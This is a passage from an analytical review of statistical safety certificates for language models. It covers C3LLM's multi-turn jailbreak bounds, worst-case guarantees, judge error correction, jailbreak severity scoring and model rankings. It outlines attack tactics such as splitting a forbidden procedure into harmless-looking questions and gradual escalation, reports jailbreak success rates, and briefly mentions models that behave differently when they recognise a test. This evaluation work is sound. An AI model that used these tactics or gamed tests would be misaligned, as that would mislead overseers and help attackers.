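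Wang and colleagues also sent all 100 questions to each model one at a time and measured the share that drew a harmful reply. In 1,078 of the 1,632 certificates for the six models, the certified lower bound was more than five percentage points above that share, and they conclude that single-turn tests substantially underestimate risk. Some of this gap must exist because a five-question conversation gives a model five chances to produce a harmful reply instead of one. A fairer comparison uses fixed five-question conversations, each with the questions about one person or book in their original order. The lower bound exceeded the failure rate of those conversations by the same margin in only 173 certificates, or 11%. Wang and colleagues count only cases where the certificate showed more risk, so the comparison doesn't show how often the fixed conversations were the stronger attack.

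The rule can also miss harm that no single reply contains. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes users who split a forbidden procedure into narrow technical questions, get an acceptable answer to each, and then combine the answers. A judge that looks for one reply revealing the goal would pass the whole conversation.

### How much the settings matter

Wang and colleagues varied the settings of this process on one randomly chosen scenario. They show results for five of the six models, but only for Llama-3.3-70B when varying the graph's similarity thresholds.

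| Setting | Values tried | Effect on the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per conversation | 1 to 9 | Generally rise for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude; change little for gpt-oss and Mistral-Large |
| Size of the question set | 50 to 150 | Change modestly |
| Upper similarity threshold | 0.7 to 1.0 | No significant change |
| Lower similarity threshold | 0.2 to 0.5 | No significant change |
| Weighting of the adaptive attacker | 1.5 to 3.5 | Change moderately; usually highest between 2 and 3 |
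| Chance of jailbreak text per message | 0% to 100% | Generally rise for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large; stay low for Claude and gpt-oss |

Mistral-Large barely responds to conversation length because its failure rate is already high in short conversations.

It's reassuring that the thresholds don't matter much, since 0.4 and 0.8 are otherwise arbitrary. But the tests can't detect small effects. With 50 conversations per run and a failure rate near 50%, chance alone gives the difference between two runs a standard deviation of ten percentage points, so a real change of that size could easily go unnoticed. A setting that hardly matters in one scenario might also matter in another.

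Most importantly, Wang and colleagues did not vary the method that produced the questions. The same three models wrote all 150 questions around people and books, so enlarging the set mostly tests whether adding similar questions makes a difference. Questions from working chemists, or in another language, might give quite different bounds, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording can shift a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. Wang and colleagues also used the same embedding model throughout and gave every eligible question equal weight, apart from the adaptive attacker's preference for moving closer or further away.

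### The average conversation and the worst one

Let *f*(γ) be the probability that the model fails when a user asks the questions in sequence γ. A certificate bounds the average of *f* over the distribution, while a worst-case guarantee would bound its maximum. The average can never be larger than the maximum:

$$\sum_{\gamma} D_n(\gamma)\,f(\gamma)\;\le\;\max_{\gamma} f(\gamma)$$

Certificates of danger are more useful than certificates of safety here too, because the worst-case failure rate is never below the average. If the average is at least 40%, then some conversation fails at least 40% of the time. A lower bound on the average is therefore also a lower bound on the worst case, but an upper bound on the average doesn't limit the worst case.

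An expert determined to find the worst conversation needs only one sequence that fails. With nine billion equally likely sequences, an upper bound of 7.1% allows about 640 million failures. If only one sequence in a million failed, there would still be 9,000 of them, and a sample of 50 would almost certainly miss them all. The expert also doesn't have to stick to the tester's 100 questions. In earlier studies that Liu and colleagues cite, human red-teamers got past deployed defenses more than 70% of the time.

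Wang and colleagues reply here with their argument against fixed lists, which is that every model fails in some conversation, so only a probability can distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one. The premise is an empirical generalization (a model that refused every message would be an exception, though a useless one), but it fits their results. Even Nova Premier, which had a median of zero failures in 50 on cybercrime under two of the four distributions, failed in other conversations.

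The argument works against a test that only checks whether a failure exists, but it doesn't show that an average over random conversations is the right replacement. Suppose one model fails in 10% of random conversations and another fails in one out of a billion, but that one is the first conversation any competent chemist would try. The second model gets a far better certificate but is more dangerous when a chemist uses it.

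One could instead measure how much effort a failure takes. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* defines the minimum conversational length of a harmful output as the length of the shortest set of user messages that produces it:

$$\operatorname{MCL}(o)=\min_{C:\,M(C)=o}\ \sum_{i}L(u_i)$$

where *L*(*u<sub>i</sub>*) is the length of the user's *i*-th message in conversation *C*. A companion measure replaces length with complexity, which the paper estimates by how improbable a language model finds the user's messages. A short message in code is hard to come up with, while a longer plea in plain words may not be. These measures do distinguish between models that all fail somewhere, and they are closer to what matters with a determined attacker.

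They don't provide a certificate of safety, though. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, since this would mean checking every shorter conversation. If a tester finds a failing conversation of 30 words, the minimum is 30 words or less, but a search that finds no failures doesn't rule them out.

### A guarantee for the worst case

Liu and colleagues try to bound the worst case directly, for a limited class of attackers. For a conversation of *k* turns they define

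$$\rho_k=\inf_{\nu\in\Pi_\epsilon}\Pr\bigl[\text{the conversation is safe after each of turns }1,\dots,k\bigr]$$

where ν is an attack strategy, Π<sub>ε</sub> is the set of strategies that the guarantee covers, and inf stands for the lowest value that any of them can force. The attacker may look at the conversation so far before choosing each message, but may change only a few characters of a prepared one. C3LLM's simulated users can ask a wide range of questions but make no attempt to find the worst, whereas this attacker always finds the worst message within a tiny range.

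GPT-4o had the best result of the six models. Its guaranteed probability of staying safe was 55% over five turns and 32% over ten. For LLaMA-2-7B, an older open-weight model, the guarantee fell from 36% over five turns to 2% over 20.

The guarantees depend on several assumptions besides the limit on edits. Liu and colleagues derive their clusters of conversation states from 500 harmless conversations, and they acknowledge that an attack may lead to states the clusters don't cover. Clustering also helps less if the conversation often moves between clusters. In their 20-turn example, clustering doubles the guarantee, but this assumes only three moves, with a 98% chance of staying safe on a turn within a cluster and 70% on a turn that moves between clusters. With six moves, the same formula gives a guarantee of 0.09, worse than the 0.12 without clusters.

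Liu and colleagues also make an assumption they call safety persistence, which concerns a conversation's distance from unsafe territory in the space of embeddings. In each turn, with probability at least β, the conversation must stay safe and keep a fixed share of that distance. The guarantee over *k* turns is then at least β<sup>*k*</sup>. They present this as an improvement when β is higher than the worst-case probability of staying safe for one turn. By their own definitions β can't be higher, because a conversation is never more likely to stay safe and keep its distance than to stay safe. But for LLaMA-2 they estimate β at 0.79 and the worst-case probability of staying safe at 0.78. β can only have come out higher because of how they estimated the two numbers, so it is doubtful that persistence alone improves the guarantee.

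Some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that without any, some systems' true safety falls exponentially with the number of turns, so no method could guarantee more. Checking that the assumptions hold for a real model is difficult. Liu and colleagues estimate most of the quantities from 100 samples per cluster, which may miss the worst message even within a small range.

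They also report that the models stayed safe more often than the guarantee required, even under gradually escalating attacks, which the guarantee doesn't formally cover. GPT-4o, for example, stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations of this kind. But the bound may fail against a stronger attack. The same paper cites near-perfect success rates for the original version of the escalation attack, which took fewer than ten turns against commercial models. If those figures are comparable, they imply a safety rate near zero, well below the 32% guaranteed for GPT-4o.

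### Ordinary users and new attacks

C3LLM's certificates don't measure how often most people's conversations with a chatbot will go wrong, because all of the test questions start from a harmful goal and most people never try to get weapon instructions. If one real conversation in 100,000 resembled the test and the model failed in half of those, such conversations would add one failure per 200,000 conversations. A certificate for ordinary use would require a random sample of ordinary conversations. Failures would probably be so rare that, by the rule of three, the sample would have to be enormous.

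An attack that someone invents after the test is a different problem, because it changes the distribution. Suppose the new attack makes up a share ε of the attack conversations that a model encounters, and the rest still resemble the test, with failure rate *p*. The overall failure rate is then somewhere in the range

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p\;\le\;p_{\text{new}}\;\le\;(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon$$

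since the new attack may never work or always work. With an upper bound of 7.1% on *p* and a new attack in only 10% of conversations, the upper bound on the overall rate rises to 16.4%. If everyone switches to the new attack, the range runs from 0% to 100%, and the old certificate is useless as evidence of safety. The same is true if the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.

A certificate of danger stays useful for longer than a certificate of safety, because attackers can keep using the old conversations after somebody invents new ones. A high lower bound therefore remains a reason for concern until the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

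### Lumos: writing the distribution down

If attacks keep changing, testers need to be able to change their distributions, and readers need to be able to see what changed. The Illinois group designed the programming language Lumos for this purpose. Chaudhary and colleagues object that earlier certificates, including C3LLM, came with custom scripts that mixed the definition of safety with the code for running the test. A small change could require rewriting the script, and a programmer could accidentally break the independence between samples that the interval relies on. They also argue that policymakers and safety researchers who aren't engineers can't audit such scripts.

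A Lumos program starts from a graph. The nodes can be questions, facts or elements of a traffic scene, and the edges connect related ones. The programmer gives each node or edge a weight, and Lumos turns the weights into probabilities. It then draws a random part of the graph, inserts it into a text template (or passes it to a tool that makes an image), sends the result to the model and checks the reply. After enough independent repetitions, it computes an interval with the Clopper–Pearson method or another certifier it offers.

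Chaudhary and colleagues rewrite C3LLM's graph paths in this form. In outline, the program picks a question, moves repeatedly to a neighboring question it has not used, puts the questions to the model in order and records a failure if any reply is harmful. A tester who wanted the conversation to end near the harmful goal would change only the step that picks the last question. Anyone comparing the two programs could see that this was the only difference.

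Lumos also records each run, which helps in tracing particular failures. A developer can do more with an example of a failure than with an interval. In one driving test, the record showed that LLaVA, a model that interprets images, could ignore a nearby road barrier and suggest driving ahead.

Chaudhary and colleagues report that current language models can write correct Lumos programs without seeing any examples, and they offer this as evidence that the language is simple. This suggests that Lumos is easy to write, at least for a language model, but not that a policymaker could read a program and notice a poorly chosen distribution.

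The program accepts any graph of questions as input, so a reader can check that the sampler picks each neighbor with equal probability and still not know whether the 100 questions resemble what an attacker would ask. The reader would have to inspect the questions to judge that, but publishing questions that reliably draw out dangerous answers is itself risky.

### Simulated users

A tester can have a second language model play the user instead of drawing questions from a fixed list. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends testing whole conversations this way. According to Business Standard, the simulated user responds to what the tested model has just written, so conversations can develop differently each time, and the model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. C3LLM uses nearly the same failure rule.

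Anthropic's reason is that people obtain harmful information by escalating gradually. Caroline Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people.

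Anthropic describes the publication as recommendations based on its own experience, though Business Standard calls it a research paper. It shows what one leading developer regards as good practice, but it doesn't measure how much more testing with a simulated user finds than following a random path through prepared questions.

Anthropic also recommends measuring how often a model turns down harmless requests. C3LLM's certified probability doesn't measure this, so a model that refused everything would get the best possible certificate.

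A probabilistic certificate can cover conversations with a simulated user. Wang and colleagues allow a second language model to alter the questions in response to the conversation, as long as the tester treats that model as part of the attack and it produces a well-defined distribution. Fifty conversations with the same simulator and instructions, each started fresh, would be independent draws, so the Clopper–Pearson formula would still apply.

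The resulting distribution would probably be more realistic, since the simulator can follow up on what the model wrote, but it would be harder to describe. A reader can work out the probability of any C3LLM path from the graph, whereas the probability of a simulated conversation depends on every parameter of the simulator. The simulator's safety training may also weaken its attacks. If the provider updates or withdraws the simulator, nobody can sample from the same distribution again, so a tester who wants others to be able to check the certificate would have to use a simulator whose weights they can archive.

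## When a harmful answer counts as catastrophic risk

In C3LLM, Wang and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic event if the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, decides that at least one reply reveals the scenario's harmful goal. The conversation counts even if nobody could use the reply to do harm.

### Catastrophe in law and company policy

Wang and colleagues define catastrophic outcomes as "highly dangerous or socially damaging responses" and cite California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025. But the act defines catastrophic risk by what happens to people and property. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single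 incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 was a political choice. An earlier draft set it at 100, as a California Assembly committee analysis shows.

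Under SB 53, an expert-level answer about a nerve agent counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to harm on the required scale. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* instead lists the scale of harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, so a single such answer would count whatever the scale of harm.

Most of C3LLM's scenarios don't fit this definition. In 40 of the 68, the model advises a person on cybercrime, while the act's clause on cyberattacks covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The 28 chemical and biological scenarios come closer to fitting it, but the judge doesn't assess whether the help was expert-level. Wang and colleagues also ran some scenarios from HarmBench's category of illegal activities and describe those results as "certified catastrophic risk" too.

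The act also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). In one reply that Wang and colleagues present as catastrophic, DeepSeek-R1 describes how a nineteenth-century scientist purified a plant poison. The act would exclude this reply if published histories contain the same steps, but C3LLM's rule has no such exception.

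Companies use another definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, describes its members' safety frameworks as built around capability thresholds. A company assesses whether a model could enable serious harm without additional safeguards and, if so, adds them. A highly capable model with good safeguards could therefore cross a threshold and still get an excellent certificate, while a weak model that answers every question with material from a school textbook could get a terrible one without crossing the threshold.

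### From an answer to a disaster

A simple product shows how much has to happen between a harmful reply and a catastrophe:

$$\text{expected harm}=N\times p\times u\times s\times H$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts to get help from the model, and *p* is the chance that an attempt produces a harmful reply. *u* is the chance that this reply gives the attacker a usable ability they couldn't have got elsewhere, *s* is the chance that the attack then succeeds, and *H* is the size of the harm. The formula from Burden and colleagues combines *u*, *s* and *H* in a single term for the harm an output does. A certificate bounds only *p*, and only for the conversations in its distribution.

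Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and the model gives a harmful reply in 10% of them. If one in 100 of those replies gives the attacker a usable new ability, and one in 1,000 of those attackers then succeeds, the model contributes to one successful attack every 1,000 years on average. If the last two rates are both ten times higher, it contributes to one every ten years, but the certificate would be the same.

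Since *u* and *s* can't exceed 1, an upper bound on *p* also limits the share of attempts that can end in disaster because of the model's help. A lower bound on *p* doesn't guarantee any minimum share, because *u* might be close to zero. DeepSeek-R1's failure rate of more than 70% on cybercrime could therefore add almost no risk, if the replies contain only what an attacker could find with a search engine. Certificates of danger are much easier to obtain than certificates of safety, but they establish less about catastrophe.

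The factors also affect one another. Attackers have reason to prefer a model that answers, so *N* probably rises with *p*. A more capable model probably has a higher *u*, so it may be more dangerous than a weak model that gives harmful replies more often. If a weak model gives harmful replies in 70% of attempts, and one in 10,000 of those replies gives the attacker a new ability, then 0.007% of attempts provide one. If a more capable model gives harmful replies in 5% of attempts, and one in 100 of those gives a new ability, then 0.05% of attempts do, about seven times as many.

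Estimating *u* requires a baseline estimate of what attackers could do without the model. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "baselining challenge" an open question. A reply also has to be good enough for an attacker to use. Anthropic's July 2026 proposal for grading jailbreaks gives a lower score to a technique whose outputs only sometimes work, because the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the ones that do. GPT-4o, the judge in C3LLM, might flag a recipe that doesn't work.

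### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested in a laboratory whether language models help untrained people. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with help from mid-2025 models or with the internet only. With model help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. These percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

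The trial suggests that the models of that time could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. More than nine in ten failed with or without a model, which suggests that they lacked more than written instructions. Even if *p* had been high, novices like these would have completed few procedures.

But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points in favor of the internet-only group to six in favor of the group with model help, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

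The result is also weak evidence about later models. If mid-2025 models had clearly helped, it would be reasonable to expect more capable successors to help too, but the lack of a clear benefit doesn't mean that later models won't help, since they may be better at working out why an experiment failed. The trial also doesn't cover people with laboratory training, who might need only one piece of advice, or cyberattacks, in which the model can do much of the work itself and manual skill hardly matters.

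### The factor a developer can measure

A defender of certificates can reply that *p* is the factor a developer controls. A company can't determine how many people want to build a weapon, and it can't ethically test how many would succeed. It can influence *u* somewhat through what the model learns, but measuring *u* takes trials like the one by Hong and colleagues, which are slow and become outdated as models improve. The company can lower *p* with refusal training and filters, and measure the new value by running more conversations. If the other factors stay the same, reducing *p* to a tenth of its value reduces the expected harm by the same proportion.

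This is a good argument for measuring *p*, but its last step is too optimistic when attackers can retry. With 20 independent tries, an attacker almost always gets a harmful reply from a model that fails 50% of the time, and still gets one 64% of the time from a model that fails 5% of the time. Reducing *p* lowers the attacker's chance of success roughly in proportion only when the expected number of failures across all tries is well below one.

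The argument also doesn't justify calling *p* a catastrophic risk. "Rate of harmful replies" would be more accurate because it doesn't imply anything about how many of those replies matter.

### When the judge is wrong

The certified figure depends on the judge even if it is read only as a rate of harmful replies. The Clopper–Pearson interval is for the probability that the judge flags a conversation. This equals the probability that a conversation is harmful only if the judge makes no errors or its errors cancel out.

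A judge can make two kinds of error, as a medical test can. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it passes. If *p* is the true failure rate, the observed rate *q* consists of the failures that the judge catches and its false alarms:

$$q=p\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for *p* gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect tests:

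$$p=\frac{q+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Suppose the judge flags 4% of conversations, with a specificity of 97% and a sensitivity of 90%. The true rate of harmful conversations is then (0.04 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.87, or about 1.1%. Out of 1,000 conversations, the judge flags about 10 harmful ones and 30 harmless ones, and misses about one harmful one.

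The same judge distorts the results of safe and dangerous models in opposite directions:

| True failure rate | Share of conversations flagged | False alarms among the flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 77% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 39% |
| 23% | 23% | 10% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 3% |
| 80% | 72.6% | 1% |

When the true rate is below about 23%, false alarms outnumber missed failures, so the model looks worse than it is. Above that rate, the reverse is true.

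This judge would flag at least one of 50 conversations 78% of the time even if the model never failed. The median would be one flagged conversation, the same as Claude Sonnet 4's median on chemical and biological scenarios under all four of C3LLM's distributions. Claude may well have failed in some of those conversations, but the count alone isn't enough to distinguish rare failures from occasional false alarms.

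Wang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o, their judge, mislabels replies, but they cite similar earlier studies to support choosing it. Their results also provide an indirect check on false alarms. Nova Premier's median was zero flags in 50 on cybercrime under two distributions, which would be unlikely if GPT-4o typically raised false alarms in more than about 1.4% of Nova's conversations. This doesn't show that false alarms are as rare for Claude, because Nova's guardrails often block content outright and a blocked reply is easy to label. A judge probably makes more mistakes on replies that explain some of the chemistry and leave out the rest.

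Specificity per reply matters more in longer conversations. The judge examines five replies per conversation, so it has five chances to raise a false alarm. If its errors are independent, it needs a specificity of 99.4% per reply to reach 97% per conversation.

The correction needs accurate values for both error rates. In the example with 4% flagged, a specificity of 96% instead of 97% would reduce the corrected rate to zero, and 98% would double it to 2.3%. A tester would need reliable labels for about 1,100 harmless conversations to estimate a specificity near 97% to within one percentage point.

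### Carrying the judge's errors into the interval

A tester who doesn't know the exact error rates can still get a valid certificate by putting bounds on them. For a certificate of safety, only missed failures matter, because ignoring false alarms can only make the bound more cautious. If the observed rate is at most *q*<sub>U</sub> and the sensitivity is at least *S*<sub>L</sub>, then

$$p\le\frac{q_U}{S_L}$$

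Suppose experts label 100 conversations as harmful and the judge misses ten of them. The upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for its miss rate is 17.6%, so its sensitivity is at least 82.4%. If the judge then flags none of 50 new conversations, the upper bound on the flag rate is 7.1%, and dividing by 0.824 gives an upper bound of 8.6% on the failure rate. The bounds on sensitivity and flag rate each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the 8.6% bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

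Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use the Clopper–Pearson formula to bound a judge's miss rate in this way. Their judge is a general-purpose model that decides whether to block a user's request, and they control it only through written instructions. They generate a fixed pool of candidate instructions, test each one on labeled attacks that were not used to write it, and keep those whose upper bound on the miss rate is below a chosen limit. They then select the one that lets through the most harmless requests.

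One of many candidates could pass by luck, so Jawad and colleagues divide the permitted error among them. With 20 candidates, showing a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes about 600 labeled attacks without a miss, compared with about 300 for a single candidate.

The method needs only the judge's yes-or-no decisions, so it also works with a closed model. On held-out tests, the selected judges missed no more attacks than the target allowed. But those tests covered attempts to hijack a system's instructions or extract private information, and the miss rates don't transfer to weapons advice. A certifier would need expert labels for the kind of replies it wants to judge, and probably separate labels for each model, since models phrase dangerous information differently.

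For a certificate of danger, the tester has to limit false alarms instead. If the judge flags at least *q*<sub>L</sub> of conversations and raises false alarms in at most a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

$$p\ge\frac{q_L-f}{1-f}$$

With *f* at 3%, DeepSeek-R1's median lower bound on cybercrime falls only from 72.1% to 71.2%. Claude's highest median lower bound on cybercrime falls from 19.5% to 17.0%, and its lower bound of 0.1% on chemical and biological scenarios disappears. Modest judge error therefore barely changes the Illinois group's most striking results, but it makes it hard to show that a fairly safe model ever fails.

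Better instructions can also reduce the errors themselves. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts, uses a panel of language models as judges, with a separate scoring guide for each prompt. Scale AI considers this more reliable than general guidelines or keyword checks. A panel can average out individual judges' mistakes, but not a misunderstanding they all share. Each adversarial prompt also has a harmless counterpart, and a tester could use the replies to look for false alarms.

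### Scoring severity

Instead of asking a judge for a yes or no, one can ask how dangerous a success would be. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a draft rating system for jailbreaks that defeat a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from zero to three:

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
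|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | About as capable in cyberattacks as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
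| Ease of discovery | Requires very heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The capability scores measure severity, and the ease scores measure likelihood. The Forum adds them up to get a rating from low to critical, and capability gain sets limits on the result. Its "likelihood" is a judgment about how easily attackers can find and use a technique, so it can't replace the probability in a certificate. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

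Anthropic's July proposal, which has four very similar scores, suggests a justification for adding the scores even though the steps from an answer to a disaster multiply. Its severity levels are roughly exponential, so each level is several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores on such a scale amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them, as with logarithms. Zero needs special treatment because it makes any product zero, but not necessarily a sum. Anthropic therefore stops scoring if a jailbreak gives the attacker no added capability.

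A certificate could borrow this idea by defining failure by severity. Suppose a judge scores the capability gain in each of 50 conversations, and 25 score at least 1, five score at least 2 and none reach 3. The 95% intervals for the rates at these three thresholds are 35.5% to 64.5%, 3.3% to 21.8%, and 0% to 7.1%. A reader would learn much more from these than from a single interval for "harmful" replies. However, the judge would need to know what attackers can already do, which is far harder to determine than whether a reply reveals a given goal.

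Evaluators can also count failures by attack technique instead of by conversation. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, counts a technique as a universal jailbreak if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. This is closer to what an attacker needs for a project with many steps. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that 1,000 randomly assembled attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attacks were independent draws, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of attacks that are universal jailbreaks would be about 5% to 8% for Grok, 1% to 3% for Gemini, and 0% to 0.4% for the other two. Expert-guided attacks were far more effective, and 500 attempts on Grok produced 385 universal jailbreaks.

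Any score for capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A certificate that used such scores could go out of date even if the model didn't change, so it would have to state the baseline and its date.

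The Forum's baseline includes other language models. If several of them become equally easy to misuse, a jailbreak of any one adds little to what attackers can get from the others, and the jailbreak's score falls even though attackers have more help than before. California's act avoids this problem because it excludes only information available from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't claim the exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

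Severity scores also leave more room for dispute than a yes-or-no judgment. Gleave and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but "contest severity". Gleave heads FAR.AI, which does such testing, so both he and the companies have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic's proposal lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's final level above the calculated one but never lower it. This limits later bargaining, though a company that does its own scoring could still score the capability gain as zero at the outset.

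## Ranking models by their certificates

In an article for Amazon about C3LLM, Wang and colleagues write that its bounds enable "meaningful comparisons across models". They have released their code so that others can run the same tests. The six models in their study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the results are now mainly useful for showing the kind of ranking that certificates can support.

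### Results for the six models

Each cell in this table gives the median lower and upper bounds, in percent, over 28 chemical and biological scenarios or 40 cybercrime scenarios. Each scenario's interval comes from 50 conversations.

| Subject | Model | Random questions, some jailbreaks | On topic | On topic, ending near the goal | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 |
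| | Nova Premier | 0.5–13.7 | 0.1–10.6 | 1.3–16.5 | 0.5–13.7 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5 | 7.2–29.1 | 4.5–24.3 | 10.1–33.7 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2–48.8 | 11.6–35.9 | 19.5–45.7 | 14.6–40.3 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1 | 22.1–49.8 | 22.9–50.8 | 21.2–48.8 |
| | Mistral-Large | 55.4–82.1 | 31.8–60.7 | 43.2–71.8 | 45.2–73.5 |
| Cybercrime | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 12.3–37.1 | 19.5–46.7 | 19.5–46.7 |
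| | Nova Premier | 0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.1–10.6 | 0–7.1 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4 | 22.9–50.8 | 30.9–59.7 | 31.8–60.7 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4–66.3 | 26.4–54.8 | 43.2–71.8 | 39.3–68.2 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 47.2–75.3 | 54.3–81.3 | 54.3–81.3 |
| | Mistral-Large | 65.2–89.2 | 40.3–69.1 | 53.3–80.5 | 56.5–83.0 |

The models fall into roughly the same order in all eight combinations of subject and attacker. Claude and Nova Premier have the lowest medians, followed by gpt-oss and then Llama, while DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large have the highest. The eight results aren't independent, because they share a judge and a method of writing questions, but the order doesn't depend on which of the four attackers is used.

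The size of the gap between models depends on the attacker. With random cybercrime questions, DeepSeek-R1 failed in a median of 42 or 43 conversations out of 50 and Claude in 4 or 5, so DeepSeek-R1 failed about nine times as often. Against the adaptive attacker, the medians were 34 or 35 for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for Claude, so DeepSeek-R1 failed about twice as often.

Wang and colleagues also tested five of the models on scenarios about other illegal activities. They suggest that Claude may be acceptable in this area, since its median upper bounds were all below 14%, but that no evaluated model appears reliably safe for cybercrime. They seem to overlook Nova Premier, whose cybercrime medians are no higher than Claude's medians for illegal activities. The illegal-activities results are a poor basis for ranking the models. Claude, gpt-oss and Llama were tested on 30 scenarios, but DeepSeek-R1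 and Mistral-Large on only the first ten, so a difference between the two groups could come from the scenarios rather than the models.

### Would a simpler test give the same order?

Models differed widely in how many of their certificates had a lower bound more than five percentage points above the failure rate in a simpler test. When the simpler test used single questions, 251 of 272 certificates for Mistral-Large met this threshold, but only 96 for Nova Premier did. When it used fixed conversations, 68 certificates met it for Mistral-Large and three each for Nova Premier and gpt-oss.

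Asking five independent questions instead of one raises a 10% failure rate by 31 points, but a 0.1% failure rate by only 0.4 points. A threshold of five points therefore makes a gap easier to find in risky models. With 50 conversations, the lower bound doesn't exceed 5% until the model has failed seven times. So finding gaps mainly in risky models wouldn't show that simple tests are misleading mainly about those models.

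For ranking, it matters more whether the simpler tests would have ordered the models differently. Readers can't tell, because Wang and colleagues publish how often the certificates exceeded the failure rates in those tests but not the rates themselves. If the order was the same, someone who only wanted a ranking could have asked 100 single questions per scenario instead of the 250 that go into each certificate.

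### Which models the intervals separate

DeepSeek-R1's median interval lies entirely above Claude's in all eight combinations. In the closest case, Claude's upper bound is 46.7% and DeepSeek-R1's lower bound is 54.3%.

Claude and Nova Premier are harder to separate. On chemical and biological scenarios, their intervals overlap under every attacker. On cybercrime, Nova Premier's intervals are entirely below Claude's under three of the four attackers, possibly because of its built-in filters.

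On chemical and biological questions, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large have identical medians under the random attacker, and Mistral-Large does worse under the other three. On cybercrime, DeepSeek-R1 does worse under three attackers and Mistral-Large does worse under the adaptive one. Either company could therefore pick a result that favored its own model, even though the two models' intervals overlap in every comparison.

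However, overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally safe. Each interval allows for chance error in one model's result, and two results are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once. For example, the medians for Claude and gpt-oss against the adaptive attacker on chemical and biological scenarios correspond to one failure in 50 and ten in 50. Their intervals overlap slightly, at 0.1% to 10.6% and 10.1% to 33.7%. A direct test would still detect a difference, because if two models with the same failure rate had 11 failures between them in 100 conversations, the split would be at least this uneven only 0.8% of the time.

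That calculation treats the medians as if they came from one scenario. A median interval is the interval for the middle scenario, not a 95% interval for the model, and it would stay the same if the scenarios above the middle became much worse. Suppose one model fails in one of 50 conversations in each of the 28 scenarios, and another does the same in 15 scenarios but fails every time in the other 13. Both get a median interval of 0.1% to 10.6%, though their average failure rates are 2% and 47.5%.

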